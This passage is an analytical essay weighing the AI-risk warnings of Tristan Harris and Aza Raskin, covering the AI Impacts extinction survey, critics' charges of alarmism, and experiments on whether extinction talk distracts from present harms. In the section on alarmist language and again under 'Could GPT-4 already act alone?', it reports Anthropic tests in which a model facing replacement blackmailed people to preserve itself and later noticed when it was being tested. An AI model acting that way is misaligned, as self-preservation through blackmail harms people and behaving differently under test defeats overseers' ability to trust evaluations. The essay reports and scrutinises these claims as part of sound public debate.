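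The 2023 survey offers better support for the dangers the hosts said they had come to discuss. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, including deepfakes, and 79% did so for manipulation of public opinion.

### Does it matter who paid?

Techdirt's article lists AI Impacts' backers at length. They include Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. The charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency company that has since collapsed, promised up to $250,000 for the 2022 survey but never paid it. Weiss-Blatt compares AI Impacts' work on AI safety to an anti-vaccine activist's research on vaccine safety.

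Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Her first point isn't very reassuring, since funders who already share a group's worries don't need to press it for results. But funding doesn't show that the answers are wrong, and Weiss-Blatt could analyse them herself because AI Impacts had published the anonymised data. She also wrote that it was no coincidence that the survey had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. That objection no longer holds, because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys in October 2025.

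A group's outlook is more likely to affect which questions it asks. Dietterich complained that some of the survey's questions require respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. His criticism of the broad question is fair, but the control question doesn't require that assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the 2023 survey and later regretted it because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace answered in Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider the risk a real concern.

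### "Don't trust one survey"

The journalist Kara Swisher told Harris in an interview that the statistic came from a single question, with around 150 responses, in a survey that had not been peer-reviewed. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey."

Harris probably made the remark after his New York Times essay, which came out on 24 March 2023. Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023), which introduces a repeat of the Swisher interview on 2 June, says he had "recently" sat down with her. According to The Daily Beast, he made the remark first and published the essay "weeks later", which would mean he had gone on using a number he had just told people not to trust. The Daily Beast's chronology is unreliable elsewhere too. It places the hosts' New York presentation a month after an open letter that appeared on 22 March, yet cites a *Wired* article from March criticising that presentation.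 The fairer complaint is that the Center left the claim on its website for years after Harris's remark.

His advice was good, and other surveys mostly give lower numbers. Grace and colleagues list several:

- In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors with a similar broad question. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.
- In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.
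- Also in 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among a group of experts that included AI specialists, and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

Karger's team asked about extinction alone and set a deadline, so its results are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts. The team also found that members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, but nobody seems to have tried the experiment on them.

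No newer survey has replaced these. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in June 2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon". The recent numbers come from individuals. Axios reported in September 2026 that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Journalists quote such people because they are famous or alarmed, so their estimates can't show what half of researchers think.

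### The plane

The comparison with a plane doesn't depend on the exact share, since few people would board if a third of the engineers gave those odds, or if half of them said 5%. But it gives researchers' guesses the authority of engineers' estimates. Engineers can test the parts of an existing aircraft and look up how often similar ones have crashed. The survey respondents were guessing about machines that nobody had built. As a group, they gave those machines an even chance of arriving by about 2060. Noah Giansiracusa, a professor quoted by The Daily Beast, called the analogy "wildly misleading". Sundin likens the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. His point is weaker now that AI is much more capable, but there are still no past cases from which to calculate the danger.

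Grace makes a more modest case for using such guesses. The surveys disprove the once-common claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Governments also have to bet on some view of the future, whether they rush a technology or regulate it, and the guesses of many informed people are at least a reason to investigate. This is a much weaker claim than the one the hosts made with their plane analogy.

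They could have stated the statistic accurately with only a little more detail. In surveys in 2022 and 2023, about half of the machine-learning researchers who answered the question saw at least a 10% chance that failure to control AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Roughly one in six of the researchers invited took part.

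## Are the warnings alarmist, and how have the hosts answered?

The hosts often use alarmist language, and they have not answered some of the best objections to it. Their predictions of what AI would soon be able to do have held up better than their critics expected in 2023.

Only some of those critics discuss Harris and Raskin. Nirit Weiss-Blatt and The Daily Beast attack them by name, and Steven Levy of *WIRED* reviewed their slide show. Others attack talk of extinction in general, mainly from the AI industry. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru names Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The journalist Gil Duran (2026) opens *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* with "AI barons", and Gebru soon adds the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, a newsletter that accompanies his podcast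 *Better Offline*, Ed Zitron (2026) directs readers to his work on the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic and on the debt that the "buzz" around them has encouraged. Objections to people who build or finance AI don't automatically apply to Harris and Raskin, who campaign against the race to build it.

### Bombs and golems

In March 2023 the hosts showed their slides in New York to more than a hundred leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business. They opened with a line from the historian Yuval Noah Harari: "What nukes are to the physical world… AI is to everything else." Levy, who was in the audience, gave a mixed verdict in his article *How to Start an AI Panic*, though The Daily Beast calls the article "scathing". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes his summary, in which he agrees that people need to be thoughtful about rolling out AI but finds it "hard to think clearly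 if it's presented as the apocalypse".

Levy's point is good because the comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't fit what the hosts were asking for. They wanted slower releases, safety testing and liability for damage, which are ways of dealing with a drug company rather than controlling a nuclear arsenal.

Weiss-Blatt objects to the hosts treating software as a creature. In Techdirt she singles out the term "Gollem-class AIs", which they adapted from the initials of "Generative Large Language Multi-Modal Model", and a line about armies of Gollems "pointed at our brains". She argues that such language exaggerates what the machines can do and leads to misguided fears. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain that the wording matters because anyone who describes an AI system as intending something has already assumed the agency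 in dispute. Senator Murphy did this when he wrote that ChatGPT had "decided" to learn chemistry.

One of Weiss-Blatt's examples is weak. She suggests that the monsters' final goal may be extinction, citing a joke in the talk about an AI that is taught to fish, teaches itself biology and oceanography, and then fishes "all the fish to extinction". But the joke is about fish dying out, not people, and the hosts were using it to make a point about skills that nobody had planned.

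Harris still talks this way. In November 2025 the Center for Humane Technology rebroadcast a conversation between him and his friend Tobias Rose-Stockwell, who has written a book about outrage on social media. Harris was more careful at first, explaining that Anthropic's researchers had put a model in a situation where it faced replacement. Later he said there were already AIs "blackmailing people and scheming and deceiving in order to keep themselves alive". Someone who heard only the later remark would think a machine had blackmailed real people. The wording is also odd because Harris, in the same hour, asked companies to build AI companions that are "not anthropomorphized".

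Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, has also kept comparing AI to the atomic bomb. While promoting The AI Doc, he said that hearing from people in the AI labs had felt like "getting a call from Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb". He went further when speaking with Rose-Stockwell, calling AI both a "positive infinity" of benefits and a "negative infinity" of things that could go wrong. Rose-Stockwell suggested nuclear energy as the nearest precedent, and Harris replied that nuclear energy can't generate everything. Taken literally, Harris's description makes it impossible to weigh the benefits against the risks, because a bet with an infinite prize and an infinite loss has no expected value, whatever the odds.

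### Could GPT-4 already act alone?

On 11 May 2023 the Center for Humane Technology released an episode in which the hosts discussed five "myths" that they thought were blocking progress: that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, that rapid release is the only way to make it safe, that America can't afford to slow down, that AI is "just a tool", and that the biggest threat is bad actors.

The hosts' answer to the fourth is also their best reply to Weiss-Blatt. They argue that a conventional tool can't run in an autonomous loop, whereas "today" anyone could give GPT-4 a goal and it could make and carry out a plan on its own.

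This was an exaggerated description of May 2023. Hobbyists had written programs such as AutoGPT, which fed GPT-4's answers back to it as new instructions so that it could plan a task and begin carrying it out. These programs often repeated the same steps or strayed from the goal. GPT-4 was more impressive as an assistant. Fortune (2023) describes a "HustleGPT Challenge", in which users documented starting companies with the model's help and condensing days or weeks of work into hours, though they still ran the companies themselves.

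The claim has done better as a forecast, because what the hosts described as already here arrived a couple of years later. In the autumn of 2025, Harris told Rose-Stockwell that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 would work on complex programming for 30 hours without interruption, and that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the company's code. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and users can give an agent called OpenClaw a credit card and let it shop online.

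This progress weakens the charge of hype, since hype means exaggerating what AI can do. The models can finish a day's work, so it isn't useful to dismiss them as "glorified Markov chains" (programs that choose each word from the odds of what follows the last few), as one reader did in a comment under Weiss-Blatt's article.

But it doesn't settle the odds of extinction. Agents that can carry out plans would also have to pursue something that led to everyone's death, and people would have to fail to stop them. Greater ability makes a loss of control more dangerous but doesn't show how likely it is, and defenders can use the same agents to find and close security holes. Harris's account of the blackmail test is more relevant to control. He said Anthropic's newer model blackmailed people less often but had become better at noticing when it was being tested. If so, its good behaviour in tests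 is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Freire and colleagues' term "agentic tool" would suit the hosts better than "Gollem". It describes a system that pursues goals with some autonomy, while people still determine its objectives, its limits and the conditions of its use. The term also shows why the hosts are wrong to say, in their answer to the fourth myth, that nobody will be able to hold autonomous agents accountable. Courts can hold the company accountable instead, as Harris recommended after meeting President Biden the following month.

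### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The AI ethics critics argue that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which helps the people selling it, and distracts from the harm AI already does. Gebru told Democracy Now! that executives were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when the discussion should be about "faulty, unreliable systems". She believes they want to regulate themselves and avoid liability under existing law. On Duran's podcast, she summarised their message as a claim that the machine will bring utopia if the good guys control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. A guest on Tech Policy Press made a similar point about OpenAI, saying its leaders had come to "look like experts, not just business people".

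This fits Altman better than it fits the podcast's hosts, who have no model to sell and want AI companies to face the liability that Gebru says they are avoiding. Harris also told Rose-Stockwell, in almost the same terms as Gebru, that each chief executive feels a moral duty to race because they think someone with worse values will otherwise get there first. But the hosts can't control who benefits from their warnings. They also got many of them from people inside the AI companies, so in 2023 they were partly passing on the industry's view of its own importance.

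Weiss-Blatt directly accuses the hosts of distracting people from deepfakes, bias, security risks and the lack of transparency. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made a more general complaint: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real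 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

The headlines about catastrophe led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them within ten years.

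One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough for some differences to appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051, against 0.05). In the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

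The first experiment also had a badly worded question. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which confuses what AI can do with what it will do. They separated likelihood from impact in the second experiment and measured capability, likelihood and impact in the third.

A more serious limit is that the experiments measured concern, and people can be very concerned about many problems at once. The experiments didn't test how senators divide their limited hours for hearings or how foundations divide their limited grant money, and the critics worry about those decisions as much as about public opinion. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of following a podcast for years. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to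 present problems.

The hosts' better defence is what they have done about present harms. In answer to their fifth myth, they argue that the biggest risk comes from ordinary uses of AI that speed up existing harm to society and the planet, which is close to what the AI ethics critics say. Harris told Rose-Stockwell that his team had worked on the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after what Harris described as a six-month shift from "homework assistant to suicide assistant". The hosts have also had Joy Buolamwini on the podcast to discuss discrimination by AI systems. But Harris and Raskin have given an episode to Mustafa Suleyman too, who called for the containment of AI while running an AI company and is closer to the kind of guest Gebru complains about.

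The hosts have responded less to criticism of which present harms they emphasise. When Rose-Stockwell asked where AI stood, Harris spoke of biological weapons, suicides, psychosis and apps full of AI-generated video. He didn't mention discrimination or exploited labour, the harms that concern the AI ethics critics most.

### Do the hosts live off fear?

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt calls what Harris does "Panic-as-a-Business". In 2022 Harris told *60 Minutes* that people share a message more when its language is more outrageous and inflammatory. The next spring he promoted The AI Dilemma on Twitter with a picture of a crashed aeroplane. Weiss-Blatt thinks Harris's warnings are worse than Altman's, because Altman at least has something other than fear to sell.

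"Business" is the weak part of the accusation, because the Center for Humane Technology is a nonprofit and Weiss-Blatt gives no figures for Harris's income or for donations after the talk. But nonprofits also need money, and the Center's page about the five myths ends with an appeal for donations. The hosts' own view of social media also makes it hard for them to defend themselves by saying they have no shareholders. In the Center's 2025 listener-questions episode, Harris said of the platforms that "it wasn't just profit, it was dominating the attention market".

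Harris's favourite rule is "If you show me the incentive, I will show you the outcome." A podcast about the dangers of AI has an incentive to be frightening, because frightening episodes reach more people. That incentive doesn't make the warnings false. The picture of the crashed plane isn't evidence of whether Harris is a sincere campaigner or a cynical one, because either could have chosen it.

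Weiss-Blatt is less fair to Harris when she defines an "AI doomer" by seven criteria and says that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky meet them all. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had called for governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres. One criterion is wanting AI stopped. Harris said in the talk that he was not asking for that, although he signed an open letter the same month demanding a six-month halt to AI development. When Weiss-Blatt later accused The AI Doc of making "the loudest doomers" look reasonable, her main example was Yudkowsky.

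Harris has at least faced hard questions in front of his own audience. Kara Swisher pressed him in an interview on whether he was preparing for doomsday, and the Center for Humane Technology thought the interview "so great" that it reran it on the podcast in June 2023. The episode's title, *AI Doomsday with Kara Swisher*, did little to counter a charge of scaremongering.

Rose-Stockwell gives the best answer to the charge. In his notes to their conversation, *Episode 3*, he admits the irony of criticising algorithms while relying on them to find an audience. Harris touched on the subject in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially* (2023). Asked whether anyone could still convey science well online, he spoke of people who think that being nuanced themselves might set an example for others. If his rule about incentives is right,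 such people will usually lose to louder rivals, so a campaigner who wants to be heard has to be loud. That would be a reasonable defence, but AI companies defend racing in the same way, arguing that restraint is useless when competitors show none, and Harris doesn't accept it from them.

### What does caution cost?

The Daily Beast's most substantial complaint is that frightened people do harm too. It blames opposition to nuclear power for higher carbon emissions, opposition to genetically modified crops for the blindness and death of children in poor countries, and panic over population for forced sterilisations in China. The last example doesn't belong, since the Chinese state was controlling people, not being careful with a technology. The other two are relevant because campaigners considered the risks of a technology but neglected the harm of doing without it.

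The article finds the same neglect in Harris's May 2023 interview with the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Harris, whose mother died of cancer, said he would have refused an AI's cure for her if it also released "some demon into the world". When Swisher compared this to a dinner-party question, he answered, "But it's real." Almost anyone would refuse a cure on those terms, but in real life nobody knows how likely such a harm is, or whether giving up the cure would prevent it.

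*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) argued that lawmakers should hold off on any new rules aimed at generative AI until the "hysteria" had passed. But waiting also does harm, which was the hosts' main lesson from social media.

The hosts answer the first two myths by saying that a damaged society may not be able to benefit from AI, and that companies can test a system with real people without immediately building it into basic infrastructure. By 2025 Harris had a fuller answer for Rose-Stockwell. He wanted "narrow" AI, designed for particular jobs such as medical research or helping teachers, instead of what he called "super-intelligent gods in a box". Rose-Stockwell thought this was pragmatic but pressed Harris on other points. He cited studies in which ChatGPT helped the least skilled workers most, which makes it look rather egalitarian.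 When Harris praised China for switching off AI photo analysis during final exams, Rose-Stockwell noted that their best example of restraint came from the Chinese Communist Party.

Harris cites the Montreal Protocol, under which some 190 countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as proof that the world can change course. Rose-Stockwell added that those chemicals had cheap alternatives, and Harris agreed. AI is a harder case because, while a substitute coolant still keeps a refrigerator cold, a tutoring program can't replace what Harris says investors are paying for, a system that could do most of a company's work.

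The conversation includes an admission that medical advances might come more slowly on this path, but neither man estimates how much more slowly or how many patients would die in the meantime. The delay might well be worth it if it prevented a catastrophe, but that depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much narrow AI would reduce that risk, and Harris gives no figure for either.

He told Rose-Stockwell that he wasn't trying to leave people in "some doomer perspective", and that he wanted them to see the danger clearly so that they could ask what to do instead. The idea that critics are the true optimists goes back to *The Social Dilemma*, where the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says it near the end. It is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the hosts have given up, since people who have given up don't usually draft liability laws. But being optimistic doesn't answer The Daily Beast's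 complaint that they ignore what their remedies would cost.
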